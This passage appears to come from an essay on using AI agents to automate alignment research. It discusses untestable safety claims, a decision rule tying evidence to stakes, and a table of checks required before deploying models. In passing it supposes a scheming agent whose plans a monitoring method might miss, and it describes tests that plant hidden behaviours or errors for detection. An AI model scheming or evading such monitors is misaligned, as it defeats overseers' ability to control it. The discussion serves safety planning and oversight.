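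Cotton-Barratt classifies choosing what to measure as conceptual research, although the people who run the experiments usually make that choice, and it is often the hardest part of their job. The classification matters because empirical research needs nearly the same skills as research on making AI more capable, so companies will automate it anyway. Cotton-Barratt concludes that there is little need to speed up that automation, and more need for people to specify which metrics the agents should try to improve.

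Direct work needs a different kind of caution from experiments because its mistakes go into the system itself, whereas someone may correct a false belief from a mistaken experiment before acting on it. Claude Sonnet 5 did something close to direct work when it wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, so the data needed checking before anyone relied on the resulting model.

Together, these replies make a good case for using agents widely on measurable problems while people keep control of the measurements. They don't refute Bowkis and colleagues' argument, which is mainly about going from many results to one decision. If agents also began to design the measurements, an error in a measurement would affect every method they later tuned to it.

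### Claims that nobody can test safely

Some claims can be tested decisively only by taking the very risk being tested. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK institute's alignment team, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works but may kill someone, while testing it on cells in a dish is safe but may poorly predict its effects in people.

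Developers trying to make AI more capable can run many tests that are both informative and fairly safe. For example, they can train a system to make money with a pretend trading account, then with a real one, and learn something from each at modest risk. The direct test of whether a superintelligent system is aligned would be to release it and see what happens. Safe alternatives, such as asking reviewers whether the research looks good, may not show whether the system is aligned.

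How serious this is depends largely on how AI progresses. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, a faulty safety method might first fail in a model that can do only limited damage, and people could learn from the failure. If capabilities jump, the first failure might also be the worst. One reader of the note is reassured because they consider progress so far rapid but very continuous. That is reasonable for the next model, but it stays reasonable only while people leave enough time between models to notice what went wrong.

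Researchers can partly test a claim that they can't test directly. They can give a small model a hidden unwanted behavior and see whether a safety method finds it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a set of research papers and a second team use an agent to look for them. They also propose using tasks that only experts can mark to learn whether AI assistance lets non-experts reach the right verdict. Each test measures how well people detect a problem when someone already knows the answer.

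Changing the decision so that it doesn't depend on the claim may be better still. A company that can't establish whether a monitoring method would catch a scheming agent can give the agent less access, so that an undetected plan would achieve less. It can also release a less capable model, or wait. These options have drawbacks, but the drawbacks are usually much easier to estimate than the probability that an untestable claim is true.

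### What to require before acting

A simple rule connects the strength of the evidence to the size of the decision. Let p be the probability that a proposal is good, B the benefit if it is, and L the loss if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means that

p / (1 − p) > L / B

A proposal from the earlier pool that has passed one check has a 15% chance of being good. It is worth trying if the benefit of success would be at least 5.5 times the loss from failure, as it easily might be with a cheap experiment. If the proposal passes two independent checks, the chance is 77%, and it is worth trying even if the loss would be up to 3.3 times the benefit. If the loss would be 1,000 times the benefit, the chance has to exceed 99.9%, and no pair of reviewers can provide that.

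Reversibility lowers L, because stopping early limits the loss to the harm already done. It helps only if somebody is watching for the failure and has the authority to stop. Even a law that officials can repeal may become permanent in practice once companies have built their businesses around it.

For catastrophic losses, the rule gives false precision, since nobody knows p to within a tenth of a percent. It makes more sense to require different kinds of checks and look for assumptions they share. The conditions below are a judgement about what is reasonable, not an experimental result, and they assume a person has already reviewed the proposal.

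| Decision | Stakes | Reversibility | Checks required before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run a small experiment | A few days and some computing | Complete | One reviewer can explain the mechanism; any AI-written code runs in a sandbox |
| Fund a limited trial | Money, and some inconvenience to volunteers | Nearly complete | Two reviewers who judged separately; a written result that would end the trial |
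| Use a training method in a product | Harm to some users | Days or weeks, if the old version is still available | Repeated experiments; held-out tests on the actual product model; a gradual release with monitoring |
| Put a policy into law | Costs to many companies, or a false sense of safety | Years | A limited trial where possible, otherwise simulations under several sets of assumptions; experts who disagree with one another; a fixed date for review |
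| Rely on one method to prevent serious harm | Many people hurt if it fails | Poor | At least two kinds of check with different blind spots; a team paid to defeat the method; a second safeguard that doesn't need the same assumptions |
| Deploy a potentially catastrophic model on the strength of AI-written research | Possibly everyone | None | All the technical checks above; a list of assumptions that the studies share, with the risk recalculated as if each were false; people who can follow the whole argument. If a decisive claim can't be tested safely, limit the model's access or don't deploy it |
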